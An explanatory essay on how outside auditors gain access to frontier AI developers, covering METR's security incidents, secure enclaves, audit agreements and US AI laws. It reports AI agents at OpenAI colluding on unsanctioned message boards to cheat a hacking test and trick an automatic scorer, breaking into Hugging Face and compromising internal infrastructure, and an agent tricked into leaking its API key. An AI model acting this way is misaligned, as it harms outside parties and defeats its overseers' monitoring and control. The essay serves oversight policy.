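The best public evidence on the likelihood of a leak is METR's (2026) account of two of its own security incidents. In March 2026, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server protected by a Google login. A flaw in the software, much of which an AI had written, disabled the login without warning and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and got an agent to reveal its API key, the code that lets a program use a developer's models. Over three weeks,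 the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations routinely involve heavy use and strange error messages, and because the developer had donated the credits, so METR received no bill. The key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to anything sensitive.

In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left a route from its public transcript viewer into a database of unpublished results. The database was meant to hold only material from public models, but it also contained some outputs from more sensitive ones. The attackers tried the route in passing, and METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw. An independent security researcher found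 it, and METR paid a reward. METR believes that nobody took sensitive information in either incident.

This account is METR's own, and METR made minor wording changes after showing the post to several of the developers it works with. An outside security firm did check its findings on the March theft. The account partly supports the developers' case, since attackers do target evaluators and an ordinary filing mistake defeated METR's system for keeping sensitive material apart. But the flaw exposed model outputs, and METR's description of the data it handles doesn't mention weights. Two near misses at one organisation are also too few to show whether evaluators are more likely to leak information than developers' own employees. American prosecutors have charged a former Google engineer with stealing details of the systems that train its models. The argument therefore depends on how much risk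 an auditor adds to the risk developers already run.

### On-site work and need-to-know rules

The simplest safeguard is to have the auditor work at the developer's offices, on the developer's computers. There the auditor can query the model, run code on its activations and read internal documents. The computers block copying to the outside, an arrangement Hurel and colleagues call a no-export environment. The developer logs each session and checks any notes or figures the auditor wants to take away. If METR had kept the sensitive outputs only on developers' machines, the flaw in its transcript viewer could not have exposed them.

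On-site work doesn't stop auditors from remembering what they saw. It also makes them more dependent on the developer, because they can't easily tell whether the logs are complete or whether the model they are testing is the one customers use. The developer can watch the auditors' tests and later train a model to pass them. Whoever checks the notes leaving the site can also withhold evidence before anyone argues about redacting the published report.

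Need-to-know rules limit how many people learn each secret. Under its confidentiality policy, METR sorts information into six levels. When a developer lets METR test an unreleased model, METR gives the model an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers on that evaluation can see its answers. Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. New employees practise answering awkward questions. METR also warns staff against less obvious slips, such as naming a project in a calendar entry shown on a meeting-room display, or confirming that METR does not have access to some model, because that helps people work out which models it can access.

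These rules reduce what any one person can leak, but the developer has to trust METR's staff to follow them, and fewer colleagues can check an evaluation for mistakes. METR also tells staff to base their comments about developers on public information and to avoid blanket statements, such as "no developer has anything close to this capability", except in official communications. This prevents staff from revealing confidential information indirectly, but it limits what some of the best-informed people can say in public debate.

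A developer can apply need-to-know rules to the auditor too. Hurel and colleagues make the developer alone responsible for deciding what an evaluator needs to know and for reviewing the pattern of the evaluator's queries. This protects training methods well, but it also lets a developer hide a problem by deciding that the auditor doesn't need to know about it.

### Secure enclaves

Auditors also have secrets, chiefly their test questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that a high-stakes test usually requires either the evaluator to expose the questions or the developer to expose the model's weights.

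A secure enclave is meant to avoid both. It is a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot look into. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out how two parties who don't trust each other can use one:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip and publishes a certificate for it, so that anyone can check that a signed message comes from a genuine chip.
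2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory. The cloud company that owns the computer cannot read it.
3. The chip computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each layer of software as it loads, and signs the results. This signed report is called an attestation.
4. The developer and the auditor each compare the fingerprints with those of the software they agreed on. If they match, the developer sends in the weights and the auditor sends in the test questions, both encrypted.
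5. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
6. When both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, releases the results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

Google DeepMind tried this in 2026 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, letting evaluators test the model without seeing its weights or showing Google the questions. AVERI used questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers, which the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions.

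The trial did not fully meet its own design. Google couldn't run the model on open-source components alone, so some of its code was neither inspected nor on the approved list, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders could not rebuild all the enclave's software to confirm its fingerprints, because the process uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not work together against them. Here the cloud provider belonged to the same company as the developer under test, which is a concern mainly for the secrecy of the evaluators' questions rather than for Google's weights.

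Even if an enclave works perfectly, its attestation identifies the software that ran but doesn't show that the developer loaded the same weights its customers use. The evaluators in this trial also had only black-box access, since they sent secret questions and judged the answers. An auditor could in principle run code on a model's activations inside an enclave, but both sides must approve the code first. That suits a fixed test much better than an investigation in which each question depends on the previous result.

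Approval also takes the most time. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot with staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. Agreeing on and running one tiny test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the material and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The pilot used no confidential material. The model was GPT-2, and the test data was five rows of a biology dataset. In the 2026 trial, legal agreements and code review were still the bottleneck.

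Running a model in an enclave takes little extra computing power if engineers set the system up well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same tasks with the protection on and off, on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 chips. With the protection on, a well-configured system processed queries about 1 to 3 per cent more slowly, while standard configurations were 30 to 40 per cent slower. Training slowed by 10 to 13 per cent, which gives a rough idea of how much fine-tuning in an enclave would slow. The chips calculate as fast as before, and nearly all the delay comes from encrypting the instructions and data that travel to and between them.

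Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company with a commercial interest in low figures, and they did not test whether the protection holds against an attacker. They also used a single server, but the largest models need many. The team that ran the 2024 pilot warned that in larger clusters, the timing of messages between chips could reveal information about the model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

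A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip manufacturer. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties the developer to specific weights without revealing them. The auditor then sends an input, and the developer returns the model's output with a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced it from that input. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights.

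A proof that the committed model produced the reported response to the auditor's input would catch the cheating developer in the second experiment by Goyal, Cen and Ho, who reports the model's response to a different input. It would not show that the auditor chose a good test. It also would not show that customers get the committed model, unless the developer also proves where their answers come from. Producing a proof takes far more computing power than running the model, so the method is hard to use on the largest models.

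Cryptographic proofs and secure enclaves cannot replace interviews with staff, such as an engineer who objected to the last release, so auditors of a whole company will always learn things the developer would rather keep private. The claim that access always brings exposure is therefore largely right about what auditors learn, but wrong about model weights, which never need to leave the developer's control.

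### Auditors who work for rivals

An auditor who has learned how one developer trains its models could help a competitor, deliberately or not. Hurel and colleagues therefore include "IP non-compete clauses" among their contractual safeguards, but don't specify what these should forbid. A ban on using the knowledge to build a competing model would hinder auditing very little, but auditing would suffer a lot if the clauses barred auditors from examining the developer's rivals.

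METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. For the study, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to some non-public information about how the companies used them. If any of the four had required METR to work with it exclusively, the study could not have included all four. Exclusive contracts would also require a separate qualified evaluator for every developer, and there are few qualified evaluators. Each evaluator would then depend on one company for income or access.

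Developers have a reasonable worry, because an evaluator that works with four of them is a more valuable target than one that works with a single company. Separating projects, as METR does, reduces what one break-in or one careless employee can expose. Developers could also restrict individuals instead of organisations, for example by keeping a researcher who has studied one company's training methods off its rivals' audits for a year. This restriction could be difficult for a small evaluator with two or three people who know how to work with activations.

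Security requirements can also reduce the number of auditors. Hurel and colleagues suggest requiring a security assessment of evaluators before they get any access. After its incidents, METR hired a security lead and bought more help from outside consultants, which a university group of three researchers probably could not afford. Such a group could more easily meet the requirements if it worked entirely on the developer's computers, because it would then hold no confidential files itself.

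## Access granted by agreement

On-site work and enclaves can make an audit safer, but the developer must first give the auditor access. Frontier developers have so far done this mostly through voluntary agreements. An agreement can specify which questions the auditor may investigate, which systems and staff the auditor may consult, and how long the work lasts. It can also bar the developer from ending the auditor's access over an unwelcome finding or punishing employees who answer the auditor's questions.

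### From informal pilots to interviews

In 2023, a team called ARC Evals, which later became METR, had early access to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR has since described this work as informal pilots or research collaborations, correcting people who took it for an audit. The team worked under a nondisclosure agreement, with no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected its results to affect the release. It also lacked "the access necessary to perform a proper evaluation". In GPT-4's system card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, OpenAI acknowledged that the team could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version, which accepted longer inputs and solved some problems better. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement of the risks would require experiments with fine-tuning and with the final version.

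Other researchers had even less assurance of keeping their access. In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for early access to forthcoming models such as o3-mini. Its *Early Access Terms* (2024) made this access "subject to change, interruption, and cancellation", so researchers had no right to finish a line of tests, even if the early results were worrying. The terms also let OpenAI review the researchers' prompts and the model's responses.

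By October 2025, Anthropic was giving METR access to internal information as well as to models. For METR's review of a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, the company shared unredacted internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. For METR's early 2026 study of the AI agents that four developers use internally, the companies also shared their models' unedited reasoning. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the study involved more direct access to non-public information than earlier outside evaluations. But until a company had approved the use of its non-public information in the report, it could withdraw for any reason without readers learning that it had taken part.

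### The Hugging Face investigation

All of these arrangements dealt with routine work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had to decide how much of its own serious failure to show outsiders. It invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. On 28 July, METR had published its views on which questions such an investigation should answer and what access it might require. The Decoder reports that METR wanted investigators to find out what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. The first visit to OpenAI began on 29 July.

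The agreed terms were much narrower. The seven questions covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration related to the attack. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, lists some of what the agreement left out: how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had compromised its security, and whether its own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. Almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July, but the agents had used unsanctioned message boards since May, and OpenAI's own infrastructure remained compromised after 13 July.

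The investigation excluded the agents' takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argues that the takeover probably reveals more than the part investigated about how severe the incident was and whether the company is fixing the cause. OpenAI published its own, less detailed report on the whole two months, but the investigators did not see it beforehand and had no mandate to check it. Readers must therefore rely on OpenAI's account for everything outside one week in July.

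The researchers also could not query the internal model that did most of the hacking. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. Apollo Research's parity rule would therefore not have helped. Without the model, investigators can read what the agents did but cannot rerun the exercise under different conditions. For example, OpenAI had accidentally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and a rerun with solvable tasks might have shown whether the agents would still have cheated.

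Time was the most obvious constraint. OpenAI initially offered two days, then invited the researchers back twice, for a total of six. Reuters reports that a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit, after the researchers pointed out gaps in the data. Cotra told reporters that the researchers' view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they learned about the complex way the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. An investigation that ended after two days, as planned, would have missed this. The researchers got the extra days because OpenAI chose to offer them.

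The shortage of time also affected the quality of the evidence. The researchers could study the logs only at OpenAI's offices, where they stayed until ten at night, and they had more than 1,000 very long transcripts to analyse. They relied on AI models similar to those involved in the incident to do this. Wijk found the models' analysis "very credulous", because the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed it. With more time, people could have checked more of the analysis.

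Even so, the investigation produced the most comprehensive public account of the incident. About 1,200 agents used a message board to help each other cheat on a hacking test, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents most often joined to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. The investigators learned this from the agents' unedited reasoning, which they could not have obtained from the public product. Greenblatt thanked OpenAI for providing the roughly 1,300 transcripts and arranging conversations with staff, and called this "an excellent precedent". An OpenAI spokesperson also called the collaboration an important precedent and said the company would use what it had learned to better support future investigations.

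The praise is reasonable, since many companies would have shown outsiders nothing. But other developers could cite this precedent to justify giving outsiders six days, seven questions and no access to the model.

### The Accord and the evaluators' letter

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to do the same. Late that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump.

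Independent evaluation is one of four safety measures in the one-page Accord. Trump has called the Accord "morally binding", but Reuters notes that it contains nothing on how the reviews should work. It therefore leaves open who chooses the evaluator, what the evaluator may see and how long the review lasts. A signatory could arguably comply by giving an evaluator of its choice a week of black-box access.

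Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter the same month. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI. They ask for three things:

- independent control of their findings;
- broad access to the developers;
- protection from retaliation.

Retaliation need not be dramatic. A developer can simply decline to renew an agreement, or give the next unreleased model to a different evaluator.

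Reuters reports that METR made a more specific proposal on 14 October, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff and to be open about any limits on access. In the negotiations that autumn, the two companies and the evaluators discussed having the developer's employees watch embedded teams as they worked, to protect trade secrets. Privacy matters in interviews because an engineer is less likely to admit a flaw in the monitoring while a colleague from another department is taking notes.

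Developers describe a more modest role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, holds that outside assessment complements a developer's internal processes. OpenAI has also described its first embedded assessments as complementing its safety cases, which are its arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use. Outsiders and developers can agree on this for much of the work, because developers know their systems best and outsiders notice different things. They disagree when the internal process is itself the problem. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, the agreement excluded questions about OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation.

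### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR may assess Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices in general, and Anthropic has given up the right to veto METR's findings. An auditor with these terms could investigate an incident like the one at Hugging Face without first negotiating a list of questions.

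Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. Excluding customer data will rarely matter for an audit of safety practices. Excluding privileged information could matter a good deal, because companies often have lawyers direct the investigation of a serious incident, and the resulting documents may be privileged. Excluding architecture matters only for some claims. For example, architecture affects how much a model can work out without writing its reasoning down, and so how much a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch.

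Anthropic is developing a scheme that places evaluators in three tiers. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish, while those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is also at an early stage, and Anthropic is in talks with Hugging Face.

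Anthropic says it starts new evaluators on tighter terms because they need to learn how its models work and establish a working relationship. This caution is sensible, given that even METR has had security problems. But it also gives new evaluators a reason to be agreeable. SecureBio is writing its current review knowing that Anthropic will consider giving it more access afterward. Published criteria for getting more access, such as passing a security assessment, would reduce this concern.

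### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as promising "deep access" to resources that its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models from different stages of training. What each organisation receives depends on its task:

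- Apollo Research is assessing whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether the company's safeguards would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model tries things and receives rewards), including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.
- Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations.
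- Goodfire is analysing the internals of models during training.

The work with Goodfire is not really an audit, because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the results to make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is evidence of Goodfire's independence, although criticising a possible future buyer is difficult. Still, letting outsiders analyse the internals of a closed model is a considerable change from January, when Charnock and colleagues knew of no such case.

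Within its chosen training run and the agreed access, METR sets its own priorities and can adjust its searches and experiments as it goes. Apollo has less freedom. Its terms are also the most fully reported of the four, partly through UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and they differ from METR's at Anthropic in several ways:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
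|---|---|---|
| People | Six employees | Six employees, for four months |
| Questions | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four agreed claims about subversion by models |
| Systems | Internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Relevant code and data, training results with the model's reasoning and rewards, and queries to selected versions of models |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | OpenAI authorises the employees, and Apollo may suggest candidates |
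| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Only agreed models and periods; OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |

OpenAI has agreed not to hide information from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable. This promise is valuable but hard to check, because Apollo can't see what OpenAI withholds and has to judge from the stated reason alone.

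Critics mainly complain that the access falls short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She compares their position to that of an employee who has no Slack and may discuss company information only with approved colleagues. If an unapproved employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

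Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators and is one of three safety employees OpenAI has since fired. He argues that embedded auditing will work only if auditors have real employee-level access and are not hired for a specific job, and he regards Altman's statement as an "overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mowshowitz, also a critic, still welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily and with credible partners. But he points out that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord and did not mention Altman's much stronger pledge.

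OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that the November agreements are a first phase, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and can request an official statement about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, and that these were chosen because they matter most for checking important safety claims.

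Both descriptions of the access can be accurate. To test whether training rewarded a model for subversion, Apollo needs the training data, the rewards and the model's reasoning, and OpenAI is providing them. Slack would add little to that test, but auditors learn through Slack and unplanned conversations about problems that nobody thought to put in the agreement. In the earlier example, where the monitoring software misses one research cluster, an engineer might mention the cluster over lunch. At Anthropic, METR could follow this up as part of its general assessment. At OpenAI, Apollo would first have to involve the company if the engineer was not on the approved list, and an engineer who knew this might not mention the cluster at all. OpenAI's agreements therefore provide serious access for the agreed claims, but not what Altman pledged.

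### Whether revocable access is guaranteed

Access is guaranteed only if the developer cannot withdraw it at will. Altman's pledge did not guarantee access, because it was a public statement that gave evaluators no rights. The Accord doesn't either, since it is voluntary and too vague for anyone to show that a company had broken it. A contract gives a stronger guarantee. For four months, Apollo can presumably insist on the material that OpenAI has agreed to provide, although the exceptions for security and intellectual property leave OpenAI a lot of discretion. Apollo's last resort would be to sue OpenAI, whose cooperation it needs for its next assessment.

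Auditors depend on future access even when developers do not pay them. METR did not take payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, in line with its usual policy, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. But this funding does not give it access to unreleased models. Between March and early November 2026, METR published two evaluations of models before their release, four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and two studies in which its staff attacked the internal monitoring systems of Anthropic and OpenAI. Almost all of this work required the companies' cooperation. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up for their privileged access.

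METR was unusually frank in its report on the four companies, writing that its work relies on strong working relationships with developers and that this affected both the study's design and smaller decisions. One result was the silent exit option. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, though a careful auditor might well omit such claims anyway. The Hugging Face investigators stood by their findings, but similarly acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. Readers can't tell how much difference this made, and the investigators may not know either.

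There is still a good case for voluntary agreements. In three years METR went from testing an unfinished model under a nondisclosure agreement to having desks and laptops at Anthropic. The terms can also improve quickly. In early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published, and within ten days Anthropic had given up its veto over METR. Developers also have reasons to keep granting access. A favourable assessment from a respected outsider is worth more than one they write themselves, and cutting off such an outsider would attract attention.

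But these incentives depend on public attention. ITPro attributes OpenAI's November agreements partly to political pressure, as they followed the Hugging Face incident and came around the time California sued the company. If attention moves elsewhere, a developer can let a four-month agreement expire without breaching it.

Other terms would make withdrawal harder. The agreement could run for a fixed period that covers several model releases and require the developer to give notice and written reasons for ending it early. It could let the auditor announce that access had ended and describe what it had not examined, unlike the silent exit in METR's study. It could also protect employees who speak to the auditor. Korbak's dismissal may have been unrelated to his work for the Hugging Face investigators, but colleagues deciding whether to talk to an auditor may not be sure of that. Press accounts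 of the 2026 agreements mention none of these protections, although protection from retaliation was one of the three demands in the evaluators' letter.

Under such terms, a developer could still leave the agreement, but others would know it had left. The terms would not bind a developer that never signs, and a company with a serious problem to hide has the most reason not to sign.

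## Access required by law

A law can bind developers that would never sign an agreement. Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. California and New York require developers to publish how they manage risks but don't require audits. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would give auditors much stronger rights than any of these states.

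### The parts of a legal right of access

A legal right of access has five parts: who holds it, who must grant access, what it covers, the grounds for refusing, and the penalty for an unjustified refusal. Any of these could determine whether the auditor in the earlier example gets the logs that reveal the unmonitored research cluster. The law has to entitle auditors, not just regulators, to request the logs. It has to apply to this developer and cover internal records as well as published policies. If the developer objects that the logs contain trade secrets, the law has to establish whether the developer may withhold them or must let the auditor read them under supervision. If the developer still refuses, someone has to be able to fine it or get a court order.

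A duty to be audited is weaker than a duty to give auditors access, because a developer can meet it by hiring an auditor and handing over very little. New York City's hiring-audit law, for example, requires a bias audit before employers use certain automated tools, but does not require the tool's maker to give the auditor access to it. An auditor who is given too little material can refuse to sign, but the company can then look for a less demanding one. If the law also requires the developer to provide what the audit needs, changing auditors doesn't help the company, because the next auditor is entitled to the same material.

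### Illinois: a required audit with an incomplete right of access

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its audit requirement begins a year later. The requirement applies to any company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A developer with less revenue is exempt, even if it spends billions on training and runs very capable models internally.

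The act entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the act. It does not list trade secrets as a reason to withhold materials. It only lets the developer protect them with security rules, such as making the auditor work on site and restricting notes and copies. On this point the act may give auditors more access than METR has at Anthropic, where the model's architecture is off limits. But the act does not require the security rules to be reasonable, and a total ban on notes could make it very hard to check thousands of pages of logs.

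"Materials" is also a narrow word. The act does not mention interviews with staff, access to the model or a deadline for handing anything over. The auditor does have to assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the responsible senior staff have enough authority, and could argue that this requires interviewing them. However, the act protects safety staff from retaliation only when they report a danger or a violation to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, not when they report it to an auditor. Other whistleblower laws may fill some of this gap.

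How much the auditor can ask for depends partly on what the developer has promised. The audit covers compliance with the act's main requirements, the most important of which is that the developer write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If the developer promises in its framework to monitor every AI agent with software, the auditor needs the logs to check, but the auditor has a much weaker claim to them if the developer promises only to monitor agents where it sees fit. The act does require the framework to cover risks from internal use, so the developer can't leave the subject out.

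The auditor must have demonstrated competence and experience of working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether this rule would exclude an auditor like Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Auditors are not licensed, and the developer chooses its own. The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few such standards exist for frontier AI, and a developer could prefer an auditor that interprets them leniently.

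Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it also sends to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. Legislators evidently expected the state to hold unredacted copies occasionally, because they exempted them from freedom-of-information requests.

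The act does not require developers to respond to audit findings. The auditor must explain significant departures from the rules and recommend improvements where possible, but the developer can ignore the recommendations. A finding could still lead to enforcement, because a developer that fails to follow its own framework violates the act, and the audit report may give the attorney general the evidence.

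The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The act penalises a developer that fails to have an audit performed, but it does not list refusing the auditor access as a violation. The attorney general could argue that an audit without the required access does not meet the law's requirements, and a court might well agree. The auditor could not bring that case, because only the attorney general can seek the penalties and the act creates no private right to sue.

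Under the five-part test, Illinois law specifies who has the right to access and who must provide it, and it leaves few excuses for refusal. But the scope of the right is vague, and the consequences of refusing access are uncertain.

### California and New York

California's best-known frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), gives auditors no right of access. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 29 September 2025. It applies to the same size of developer as the Illinois act, which took much of its text from the California law. A large developer must publish a framework that includes how it uses outside assessors. When it releases a model, it must also state how far outside evaluators were involved, though it could truthfully report that none were. The law sets no qualifications for auditors and does not require anyone to produce, receive or respond to an audit report.

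SB 53 can still strengthen a voluntary promise. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million when a developer breaks its own framework, so a company whose framework lets evaluators interview staff would risk one for blocking the interviews. But the company could delete the promise if it published the change and its reasons. Goyal and colleagues note that the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger the law's mandatory reporting, because SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly, mostly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

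New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires disclosure and incident reports, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. It too sets no rules on auditors' access or qualifications, who receives an audit report, or how the developer must respond to it. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the Illinois act goes further than both states' laws by requiring an annual independent audit.

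California added two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. The companies they assess may pay them at market rates, regardless of the result, but must not control them. Each organization must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, funding and governance, but does not have to report what it found at any developer.

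SB 813 states that it does not require any company to hire a designated auditor or undergo an audit. It therefore contains no right of access, no duty to respond and no penalty for developers, although an auditor can lose its designation. The main incentive for developers is that if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive. This could persuade a developer that expects lawsuits to volunteer for an audit, though probably only one it expects to pass.

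The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by 2029. According to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must then register before selling or conducting the audits it covers. They may not negotiate a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or business relationship would impair their independence. The auditor gives the report to the audited company. The digest mentions no other recipient, no right of access for the auditor and no duty on the company to respond. The penalties apply to auditors, who can lose their registration and be referred to the attorney general.

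In his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, argues that California has to lead because Washington is "unable or unwilling" to. SB 813 and the Illinois law both address a real gap, since there is no established accreditation for AI auditors. Oddly, California will soon accredit auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire them, while Illinois will require audits even though nobody has accredited the auditors. A developer could hire a California-designated auditor for its Illinois audit, and Illinois could encourage this by treating the designation as evidence of competence.

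### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is still only a bill. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It went to two House committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of 9 September.

The bill would create two kinds of audit for companies that train models above the same computing threshold. Large developers would have a yearly check on whether they follow their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. Very large developers would also need a licensed auditor to continuously assess whether their precautions are good enough.

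| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | FRONTIER Act: licensed assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue above $500 million in the past year | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Access | Necessary materials | Timely access to necessary materials, records, staff and systems | The same, unredacted and on request, including for ongoing monitoring |
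| Auditor | Competent, no financial interest | Competent, no financial interest | Licensed, and independent of the AI industry |
| Report goes to | Developer, then a redacted copy to the state and the public | Developer, then a redacted copy to officials and the public | Developer and Commerce Department at the same time, then a redacted copy to the public |
| Duty to respond | None | None | Written reply within 14 days |
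| Maximum penalty for refusing access | None stated | $1 million a day | $1 million a day |

The bill's wording closes the main gaps in the Illinois right. Auditors could interview staff and examine systems, and refusing them would itself be a violation. Auditors still could not sue, but a licensed auditor could refer the refusal to the US attorney general, who could ask a court for an injunction. State attorneys general who opt in to the scheme could do the same. For a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, a court order to open its records is probably a bigger threat than a fine that could reach $365 million in a year.

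In the licensed assessment, the developer's security rules would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. The auditor would have to describe any significant limit on access in a report sent directly to the Commerce Department. A developer could still withhold something by arguing that it isn't reasonably necessary, but it could not do so quietly, whereas companies in METR's study could, using the silent exit option.

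The licensed auditor would also have reason to ask for more, because it would judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate and not just whether the developer kept its promises. A vague framework would no longer limit the audit, since the auditor could report the vagueness as a finding. Under the bill, precautions are adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This standard is difficult to apply. An auditor would have to compare, say, faster drug discovery with a small and very uncertain chance of thousands of deaths, and a developer that dislikes the result could dispute either side of the comparison.

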